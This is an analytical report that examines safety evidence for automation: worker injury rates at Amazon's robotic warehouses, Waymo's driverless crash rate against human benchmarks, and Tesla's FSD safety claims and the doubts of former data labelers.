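Burtch and colleagues also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. According to George Mason University, workers at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and preferred it to work at older centres. They also described much higher targets, in some cases two to three times those elsewhere, and monotony that left some burnt out and made others "zone out". According to Such Science, the posts were on Reddit, and workers found robotic sites physically easier but more mentally stressful.

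These accounts match the injury data. Less lifting and walking should reduce the injuries that keep people at home, while more repetition should increase strains. Workers can feel both changes directly, but those who post about their employer are not a random sample, so their posts are better evidence of how the injuries came about than of how many there were.

Other accounts are harder to use. 凤凰网's *亚马逊"机器人员工"数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the Strategic Organizing Center collected nearly 1,000 responses from Amazon workers online in February 2021. Respondents agreed that robots had quickened the pace and greatly raised the risk of injury. They could judge the pace well, but they inferred the risk. The Center is also a union coalition, with as much interest in the answers as a software seller has in a survey of its customers. Amazon quoted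 a leader at a Texas site who had started there as a picker and packer and said that robots were reducing repetitive tasks. This contradicts the forum posts, and it comes from one employee whom the company chose.

A survey of Amazon's warehouses more generally raises doubts about the injury logs. Day (2023), in *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years*, reports that more than two thirds of surveyed workers had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion from the job. Exhaustion is not a recordable injury, but a worker who takes unpaid leave for a sore shoulder without reporting it is missing from the lost-time rate.

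### The Senate report and Amazon's reply

In December 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, a report on its 18-month investigation. The report concludes that Amazon's demands for speed cause high rates of injury and that the company knew it. Nearly 500 workers told the committee about their experiences, and its staff conducted 135 interviews. Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. The workers had answered an appeal from a committee investigating unsafe conditions, so their stories can't show how common such experiences were.

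Two internal Amazon studies are stronger evidence because the company had the full data. One, Project Soteria, began in 2020, when injury rates had fallen and Amazon had relaxed production pressure to make room for pandemic precautions. The team recommended changes to the rules on time off and on discipline for slow work. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* says that the study found both changes reduced the risk of injury, and that leaders refused to make them permanent because they might "negatively impact" productivity. Amazon's spokesperson, Kelly Nantel, replied that a second team had reviewed the methods and findings and judged them invalid. The pandemic changed staffing, orders and the layout of the work at once, so confounding is a reasonable worry, though it doesn't prove that the first team was wrong.

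The other study, Project Elderwand, estimated how many repetitive movements a picker could make in a shift before the risk of lower-back injury increased. *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, gives the limit as 1,940 in a ten-hour shift. The committee found that Amazon never enforced it. If each item takes one such movement, a picker working at 100 items an hour makes about 1,000 in a shift, roughly half the limit. At 400 an hour, the top figure reported for robotic sites, the picker passes the limit in less than five hours. This assumes the highest target and no pauses, but it shows how robots could add strain even while they remove walking and lifting.

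Amazon called the main premise of the Senate report "fundamentally flawed". It argued that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as the company became faster. Instead, 3E reports that from 2019 to 2023 Amazon's US recordable incident rate fell by 28 percent and its lost-time incident rate fell by 75 percent.

The timing of the fall weakens this argument. A 28 percent drop to 6.5 cases per 100 workers in 2023 implies a rate of about 9.0 in 2019. The rate was already 6.6 in 2020, so nearly all of the improvement came in the year when Amazon had eased the pressure on workers. The rate then rose to 7.9 in 2021. The decline since 2021 is better evidence for Amazon, because the committee says the company was still demanding high speeds in 2024.

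Each side also benefits from its choice of starting year. Amazon measures from 2019, so its comparison includes the large drop between 2019 and 2020. The Strategic Organizing Center measures from 2020, the last full year before Amazon promised to halve its injury rate, so its comparison excludes that drop.

The choice of benchmark has a similar effect. Sites that Amazon classes as warehouses recorded 6.5 cases per 100 workers in 2023. That is 76 percent above the rate of 3.7 at other companies' warehouses, but 35 percent above the Bureau of Labor Statistics average of 4.8 for all warehouses, which includes Amazon's own. Amazon has preferred the Bureau's average of 5.4 for sites with more than 1,000 workers, and its rate is 20 percent above that. But The Nation (2024) reports that Amazon accounts for 79 percent of employment and 86 percent of injuries at warehouses of about that size, so its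 rate there is roughly 1.6 times that of its large competitors.

Amazon's warehouses had 1.0 lost-time cases per 100 workers in 2024, compared with about 1.4 in the rest of the industry. But their light-duty rate was about three times as high as elsewhere, at 4.9 compared with 1.6. Amazon may be more willing than other employers to offer light duty, which would make lost-time rates a poor basis for comparing it with them.

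The total is a more reliable basis for comparing companies only if they record injuries equally well. The Senate report alleges that staff at Amazon's on-site first-aid clinics delayed sending injured workers to outside doctors. Treatment beyond first aid makes an injury recordable, so these delays could keep cases out of the log.

### The newest figures

Amazon reported in March 2026 that its worldwide recordable rate was 43 percent lower in 2025 than in 2019, and its lost-time rate 70 percent lower. In American warehousing, the rates fell by 39 and 79 percent. Because 393 sites changed category in 2021, the figures for warehousing alone could be misleading unless Amazon sorted the earlier data in the same way.

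Amazon's recordable injury rate in American warehousing fell by 16 percent in 2025, while its lost-time rate stayed flat. Moving people from sick leave to light duty can't produce that pattern. Either fewer workers had injuries that needed light duty or medical treatment, or Amazon recorded fewer of those injuries.

The union coalition counted 6.0 cases per 100 workers across Amazon's American warehouse and delivery sites in 2024, the latest year it has covered. Amazon reported a 19 percent fall in its courier category for 2025, so the combined rate that year was probably about 5. Meeting the promise to halve the 2020 rate would have required a rate of 3.3.

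InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026) says Amazon has dismissed its critics' findings on robots as flawed and based on outdated data. The data are old, but Amazon's new totals can't replace them because they combine sites with and without robots. Amazon also told reporters that it would more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026. Comparing rates for each type of case before and after the arms arrive, and with rates at similar sites still waiting for them, would show whether the arms reduce strains, which now make up more than half of Amazon's recordable injuries.

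## Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The taxis have no earlier record with human drivers, so Waymo compares them with a benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, chance has little effect on the result, so most of the doubt concerns the benchmark.

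### From crash reports to 82 percent

The crash count comes from reports that companies must file under the Standing General Order. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued this order in 2021 to collect data on crashes involving automated driving. Waymo counts every crash of a driverless car in which anyone was reportedly hurt, regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records would not count an untouched car either.

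To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo counts the passenger vehicles involved in police-reported crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways, and divides by the miles people drove there. When two human drivers collide, both vehicles count toward the human total, but a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one vehicle to Waymo's. Nationally, human drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would make its cars look much worse than they are.

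Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate in two ways. It first corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police, which would make the true rate about 47 percent higher than the recorded one. Waymo also reweights the human rate to match where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8 per million miles. If Waymo's cars do 75 percent of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.0.

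These steps give a benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1,023 crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 corresponds to about 182 crashes, which is 82 percent fewer. The 95 percent range for 182 crashes is 157 to 210, using the formula that Hallowell and colleagues recommend for injury counts, so the reduction would be between 79 and 85 percent if the benchmark were exactly right. Without the correction for under-reporting, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 percent.

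Nearly half of the avoided crashes are collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 crashes compared with the benchmark prediction of 404. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 compared with a predicted 169.

Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, but this is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 predicted. The company counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists it as unknown if it can't get the report in time. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas injury lawyer's page based on federal files, lists four Waymo crashes labelled serious with hospitalisation and one death between June 2025 and July 2026 alone. Police may have rated some of those injuries as less severe. Even with ten serious crashes instead of three, the reduction would be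 83 percent.

### Sorting 736 crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. It used the same federal reports but handled under-reporting differently.

NHTSA designed the Standing General Order mainly to find defects, and the files collected under it are awkward to use for calculating crash rates. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot, which few human drivers would report to the police. The files often contain several reports of the same crash. Companies write the descriptions themselves and can black out parts of them. They don't have to report how many miles their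 cars drove.

The researchers reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They cut these to 736, mostly by removing incidents that happened off public roads, had a human driving, or involved no real crash. They then read each description and, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups, which together made up 22 percent of the 736.

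Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Its driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (range 60 to 75 percent), and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The human rate weights four cities by human miles driven, and Los Angeles accounts for 41 percent of those miles but only 10 percent of Waymo's. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles instead changes the overall difference only slightly, to 67 percent.

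The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 would put Waymo's crash rate 83 percent above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers firmly considered reportable would put it 88 percent below.

Teoh and colleagues checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the federal data, such as a police agency investigating the crash. They found such signs in 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 percent of the crashes they rejected. Because the rejected group was so large, these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. They nevertheless concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless cars, counting crashes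 with police involvement would give a reduction of about 59 percent. That may be too low, because officers can attend a crash without filing a report.

The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a guide to studies of this kind, makes reconciling different reporting rules a central recommendation. It also recommends giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. An extra 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate when the starting point is 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter when the starting point is 750,000. Teoh and Kidd wrote the checklist with researchers from Waymo and elsewhere, so the two comparisons share some ideas about good method. Both also use Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports.

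### San Francisco and Austin

The IIHS study found only 35 percent fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there.

| San Francisco comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all police-reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
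| Waymo, injury crashes | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

Much of the gap arises because the 35 percent figure covers crashes of every severity. The reduction for injury crashes alone is 76 percent in the study's figures, though this is based on only five Waymo crashes.

The human rate for all crashes in San Francisco also looks too low. Injury crashes made up 53 percent of human drivers' crashes there, compared with 44 percent in Los Angeles and 29 percent in Phoenix. Police around San Francisco probably record fewer minor crashes, and Streetsblog SF (2026) also suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the result. If San Francisco had the same injury share as Los Angeles, its human rate would be about 2.9, and Waymo's rate would be 47 percent below that. The estimate of human mileage is another reason to doubt the human rate, since it rose by 29 percent in 2024 while recorded crashes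 fell by 4 percent.

The rest of the gap comes mainly from the benchmark for injury crashes. Waymo's figure of 6.71 is more than five times the study's 1.27. The correction for under-reporting explains a factor of about 1.5, and geography probably explains most of the remaining factor of 3.6. Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco County during the study, but the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo also reweights its benchmark toward the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy.

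Waymo's rate is also higher in its version, partly because it counts minor injuries that the IIHS researchers thought nobody would report to the police.

San Francisco strongly affects Waymo's overall result. The Bay Area accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 54 percent of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. Replacing the San Francisco benchmark with the study's rate, corrected for under-reporting, would lower Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82 to 71 percent. Also removing the under-reporting correction everywhere would lower it to 57 percent. This last test is deliberately harsh, because it compares city-centre driving with driving across the whole region and assumes that people report every injury crash. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark, but Waymo's injury crash rate remains well below the human rate in each of these comparisons.

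In Austin, the IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, so one fewer would have put its rate 48 percent below the human rate.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims measure harm without relying on police records or on anyone's reading of crash descriptions. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of third-party claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine claims for property damage and two for injury. The property damage rate was 88 percent below the rate for human drivers in the same areas, and the injury rate was 92 percent below, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

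When the comparison included only newer human-driven vehicles, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so vehicle age explains little of the difference. Because there were only two injury claims, the reduction in injury claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 99 percent.

Liability claims also partly measure responsibility. A driver who rear-ends a stopped Waymo has little ground for a claim against the company, so these figures should favour a cautious car more than a count of all crashes would. The study was not independent of Waymo, although the claims are an independent source of data on outcomes.

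### Too few miles to settle the question of deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. If fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none is *e*⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the expected number, and it falls to about 5 percent when *n* is three. Even a record of no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above 3 ÷ 271.3 million, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

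In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo had no fatal crashes, the upper limit on its rate would be half the human rate. The data could therefore establish only a 50 percent reduction in fatal crashes, far less than the 82 percent reduction Waymo reports for injury crashes.

Reyes lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026, two of them before the end of June. The first happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, when a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that a passenger in another car died. The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. Waymo reported that a motorcyclist hit the back of one of its cars as it slowed to turn into a parking lot, and that another car then struck him. The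 third happened in Dallas in August 2026, outside both the comparison period and the cities Waymo compared. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), police said that a car had hit the man before he struck the Waymo.

Waymo vehicles were involved in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.74 per 100 million. At the human rate, about six would be expected over that distance. Nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of these deaths, but a fair comparison has to count them because the human rate also includes drivers who were not at fault. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, there would be about a 6 percent chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. The count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 96 percent lower than the human rate to 21 percent higher. The comparison somewhat favors Waymo because the human rate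 includes faster roads than those on which Waymo usually drives.

Waymo also cites its simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they are a surrogate measure from the company's own model.

### Objections and Waymo's replies

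Critics can object that Waymo built the benchmark it judges itself by. The company replies that peer-reviewed journals have published its methods and that anyone can download the crash identifiers, mileage and data on human drivers to repeat the calculation. This makes errors easier to find, but outsiders still rely on Waymo to report its crashes and miles accurately.

The benchmark also includes people who were drunk, distracted or driving aggressively. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than such a mixed group does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo says it wants to measure how its cars change current conditions, and that nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate local crash rates for sober drivers or taxi drivers.

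About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, and a crash is less likely to injure someone when one vehicle is empty. In the IIHS study, 81 percent of crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of those with an occupied one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless crashes from several companies. Among the more severe crashes, 14 percent of those with empty cars and 44 percent of those with occupied cars caused injuries, compared with 66 percent of similar crashes of human-driven cars. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

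Waymo accepts that empty cars contribute to the lower injury rate. But it also counts injuries to people in other vehicles and on the street, and its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle were also 82 percent below the benchmark, which is a strong reply to the concern about empty cars. As a rough check, if all of Waymo's crashes had the injury share that Jang found for occupied cars, its 182 injury crashes would become about 284, still 72 percent below the benchmark.

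Miles driven without a passenger also add crashes. If a taxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, Waymo's rate would be 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, which is 64 percent below the benchmark for people driving themselves, instead of 82 percent. Waymo argues that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised overall traffic by more than 80 percent. That calculation doesn't apply to trips that people would otherwise not have made, because every extra mile adds some crashes.

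Both comparisons exclude freeways. In the IIHS data, 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements took place on freeways and interstates. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison and plans to publish one later. Excluding freeways for both Waymo and human drivers is fair, but the 82 percent figure cannot support a claim about freeway safety.

Jang notes that each software release can abruptly change the risk of the whole fleet, whereas the human driving population changes slowly. A total covering several years could hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that shorter periods contain fewer crashes, so results from them are less certain.

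Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at the end of 2025, after about 171 million miles. The reduction was still 82 percent after 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026) and after 271.3 million. It must therefore have been close to 82 percent over the 100 million miles added since the end of 2025. A software release that raised the crash rate for a few weeks might still not visibly change that average.

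### Who hit whom

These crash rates don't measure how often Waymo was to blame. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, another road user hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction or ran into a moving one. According to the review, Waymo probably could not have prevented most of the 78 crashes.

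The descriptions came from Waymo, however, and wording can influence a reader's judgment. When Jang had an AI model classify crashes from the companies' descriptions, the model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party. Human readers may do better, but the IIHS researchers also relied on company descriptions to decide which crashes counted and who had caused them.

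A car that brakes too readily might also cause other drivers to rear-end it, but the available rates don't suggest that this outweighs the benefits of caution. In the IIHS study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, although the uncertainty range narrowly includes no difference.

### What the crash rate leaves out

A stopped Waymo can contribute to a crash without being hit. In October 2025, a routing error sent one onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge before the company had cleared it for freeway driving. It stopped in the right lane just beyond an entrance ramp. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

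Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but its published method excludes it from the comparison because nothing hit the Waymo and because it happened on a freeway. Excluding crashes without contact is reasonable, since police data also omit human drivers who cause crashes without being hit. But it leaves out a type of harm that may be more common with driverless cars, which sometimes stop where a person would keep moving. Only two of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed involved no contact with the Waymo, so including such cases would barely change the 82 percent figure.

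Other failures don't involve a crash. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). Such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data, and a death caused by one would probably not count in Waymo's crash rate. Smart Cities Dive also mentions Waymos driving into flooded streets and passing stopped school buses. A passenger in Miami described a Waymo that stopped across a freeway ramp for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it.

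Human drivers also block ambulances and pass school buses, but these events are difficult to compare with Waymo's because nobody publishes a human benchmark or the relevant exposure. For ambulances, a fair comparison would require data on how often each group encounters one and how often it delays one.

Waymo's problems on freeways also show that crash counts can miss dangerous driving. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the company suspended freeway service on 19 May 2026 and recalled about 4,000 vehicles. Federal records listed 13 cases of its cars entering closed highway construction areas in Phoenix and the Bay Area. A car that drives into a closed work zone puts workers at risk, but if it hits nothing, it adds no crash to the count. Waymo told FOX Business that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That figure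 isn't limited to freeways or closed roads, so it can't be used to calculate how often the cars fail to recognise a freeway closure.

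## Tesla's safety statistics and the doubts of its own workers

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes on most roads, but the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Its crash rate therefore measures the driver and the system together, while the crash rate of a Waymo taxi, which has no driver, measures the system alone. If FSD starts to run a red light and the driver brakes in time, Tesla has no crash to count. A low crash rate can't show how safely the car would drive with nobody watching.

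Tesla's leaders have nevertheless cited the rate while promising fully driverless cars. In July 2025, a month after the company launched a robotaxi pilot in Austin, its chief financial officer called a car on FSD "10x safer". Reuters published an investigation of such claims in May 2026. It interviewed nine former data labelers, who had marked good and bad driving in video from customers' cars to help train the software. Seven said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. Reuters also asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten said the statistics amounted to misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

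### From ten times safer to about three

Tesla got the figure of ten by dividing the average distance its cars covered between crashes that set off an airbag by the average distance American vehicles covered between crashes that required a tow truck. The Tesla cars had either FSD or Autopilot, the company's simpler highway system, switched on. Many cars need towing even when no airbag inflates. Tesla also explains that it counted every vehicle in the tow-truck crashes, so a car whose owner drove it home counts if the other car needed towing.

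Suppose Teslas average 6 million miles between airbag crashes and American vehicles average 600,000 miles between tow-away crashes, a ratio of ten. If an airbag inflated in only a third of the vehicles in the tow-away group, American vehicles average 1.8 million miles between airbag crashes, and the ratio drops to 3.3. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, did this calculation with the real data for Reuters and got about three. Two other researchers checked his work and agreed.

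Tesla defends the tow-away data as the closest federal match for its own crashes, since most crashes in the general police sample only damage property and the fatal-crash records cover only the worst. That is a reasonable argument, but the same database records which crashes set off airbags, and Tesla could have used those. Tesla also made no allowance for crashes that nobody reported to the police. This omission works against Tesla because it makes other drivers look safer than they are, though the effect is probably modest for crashes that need a tow truck.

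In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot miles from the calculation and lowered its claim to seven times. If the same correction applies, that figure falls to about 2.3. The claim has since risen again. In July 2026 凤凰网 reported that Tesla's latest impact report put major collisions with driver assistance at one eighth of the American average. Tesla has also estimated that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year in the United States. This estimate assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

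### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Benedetti doesn't accept three as the true effect, because the corrected figure still compares different cars on different roads. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8 years old and often lacks automatic emergency braking. Tesla's *Article 39*, a file of evidence the company prepared for European regulators in 2026, suggests how much that difference matters. Among manually driven Teslas, those with features like automatic emergency braking had 57 percent fewer major collisions per mile than older cars without them.

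Tesla argues that the most direct test is to compare FSD with manual driving in modern Teslas. This comparison is much better because both groups of cars have similar safety features and record crashes with the same sensors. The table covers North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or a similar one-use restraint.

| Type of road | Manual driving: major collisions per million miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Difference |
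|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 (2,430 collisions) | 0.118 (142) | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 0.459 (1,153) | 0.144 (29) | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 0.760 (6,275) | 0.383 (162) | 50% lower |
| Local access | 0.999 (2,810) | 0.597 (49) | 40% lower |
| All roads | 0.507 (12,668) | 0.200 (382) | 61% lower |

The bottom row overstates FSD's advantage because FSD did 63 percent of its miles on highways, compared with 46 percent for manual driving. At the manual rate for each type of road, FSD's miles would have produced about 753 major collisions. It had 382, which is 49 percent fewer, and that gap is too large to be due to chance. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar ratio from Tesla's public report. He divided 8.9 million miles per crash with FSD by 5 million without it and got 1.8,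 apparently for highways.

Comparing similar cars on similar roads reduces the headline figure from ten to 1.8. Koopman doesn't accept 1.8 as the effect of FSD either, mainly because drivers decide when to switch it on.

FSD could appear to reduce collisions without preventing any if drivers use it mostly on easy miles. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million easy city miles, with 0.4 major collisions per million, and 50 million hard ones, with 1.2, and FSD changes neither rate. If drivers use FSD for 18 million of the easy miles and 2 million of the hard ones, the FSD miles will have 0.48 collisions per million and the manual miles 0.88, so the FSD rate will be 45 percent lower. According to Reuters, research shows that drivers often avoid such systems in complicated traffic, and Koopman cites reports of FSD switching itself off in sun glare. Drivers who pay for FSD may also differ from those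 who don't. The FSD figures cover only cars with a particular generation of Tesla's computer, a restriction that apparently doesn't apply to the manual group.

Tesla concedes most of this in the European file. It says that it can't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and that readers should treat the results as associations, not causal estimates. But in its public explanation of the same comparison, Tesla calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

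Critics also object that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA requires companies to report crashes if it was on in the last 30 seconds. Tesla therefore counts a crash ten seconds after the driver takes over as manual driving. To erase the difference in the table by itself, the longer window would have to add about 370 collisions, nearly as many as Tesla counted. A rough check suggests that it doesn't add that many. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post, gives counts of airbag crashes, apparently from the federal reports, that imply about 39 a month in the first nine months of 2025. Tesla's file has 38 a month. If the longer window added many crashes, the federal figure should be clearly higher, though it may also be incomplete, since Koopman notes that NHTSA is investigating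 how Tesla reports crashes.

Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that transmits the data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. Missing crashes make Teslas look safer when they are compared with national police records. The problem is smaller when both groups are Teslas, because manually driven cars lose their transmitters in the same way, but the comparison is still weakest for deaths, which people care about most. Tesla does not publish a separate fatality rate.

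### What the labelers could know

The former labelers told Reuters about cars that failed to pull over for emergency vehicles, didn't brake on freeway off-ramps and struck animals at speed. Two recalled near misses with children. One reported a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not see the videos and relied on the workers' descriptions.

Labelers watch selected clips and don't see the millions of uneventful miles in between. Managers assigned the clips, so a worker may have seen more of the worst failures than most colleagues, or none. FSD drove about 1.9 billion miles in the period covered by the table. If it made a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles, there would be about 19,000 clips, or more than 60 for each of the roughly 300 people in Tesla's Utah labeling office. If it made one every million miles, there would be about six each. In either case a labeler could truthfully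 say "We have all seen it fail", as one did, although the first system would be ten times as dangerous.

The nine labelers had all left a department with low pay and high turnover, and they had agreed to talk to reporters, so seven out of nine isn't an estimate of what labelers in general think. The ten researchers' verdict is different because they gave reasons that anyone can check against Tesla's published method.

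A single genuine clip can show that a failure happens. Several of the workers' accounts also match other evidence. When Reuters published its report, NHTSA had four open investigations into FSD and Autopilot. One concerned dozens of cases in which cars on FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. Another concerned at least nine incidents in fog, glare or other poor visibility, one of which was fatal.

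The workers' accounts are more reliable about their own jobs than about FSD's failure rate. Five said that clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and others higher up treated as a low priority. Others described months of filming and labeling the streets of Austin before the robotaxi launch, even though Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said the system needed no such local maps. If they are right, good results in Austin are weak evidence of how the system would perform in other cities. One worker also recalled two office screens showing the average distance between driver interventions, which went "up and down like the stock market" without consistent improvement. Tesla tells European regulators that drivers now disengage the system less often. The figures on those screens, if Tesla published them, would be more informative than the worker's recollection or the company's claim.

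Retelling can make a single failure sound like a recurring one. Reuters reported one case of a Tesla hitting a concrete wall. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA about the investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote that the workers had viewed "repeated incidents" and listed the wall collision first (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

Tesla's crash rate can be accurate and the labelers' distrust still justified. Suppose that once every 50,000 miles the software makes an error that would cause a major collision, and drivers catch 99 out of 100 of these errors. The car would then have one major collision every 5 million miles, the rate Tesla's table shows for FSD on all roads. Without a driver supervising, it would crash about 40 times as often per mile as a manually driven Tesla, which averages roughly 2 million miles between major collisions, so a labeler would be right to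 refuse to ride in it.

The example depends on drivers staying alert. Tesla reports that its monitoring system detected 67 percent fewer fatigue events per highway mile with FSD on than in manual driving. This is a surrogate measure, and a drowsy driver may be harder to detect when the car is steering. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a congressman has asked NHTSA whether the monitoring works. The films show that some drivers fall asleep but, like the labelers' clips, they don't show how often it happens.

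### Insurance losses and crash counts

Insurers receive claims even if the crash destroys the car's transmitter. Koopman says IIHS, the insurers' research body, concluded that features like FSD are conveniences, not safety features. He also cites its loss data, which show a lackluster record for Teslas on injury and medical claims.

Loss figures for whole models are a weak test of FSD, however, because it accounted for only about 7 percent of the miles in Tesla's North American data. Even if FSD prevented half of the major collisions on those miles, the fleet's total would have fallen by less than 3 percent. Comparing claims per car between owners of the same model with and without FSD would be more useful. It would count every mile, so nobody could improve the result by using FSD only for easy driving, though the two groups of owners might still differ. Koopman notes that Tesla could look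 for injuries and deaths in the data from its own insurance business.

Critics' crash counts need as much care as Tesla's claims because they don't account for miles driven. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in federal records. Tesla's FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, so monthly crashes could reach a record even while the risk per mile was falling.

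Motorhead's post argues that crashes are growing faster than miles driven. It also reports that the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent in about a year. At the 2025 rates in Tesla's table, that shift alone would raise the overall rate of major collisions by about 7 percent, even if FSD became no worse on any road.

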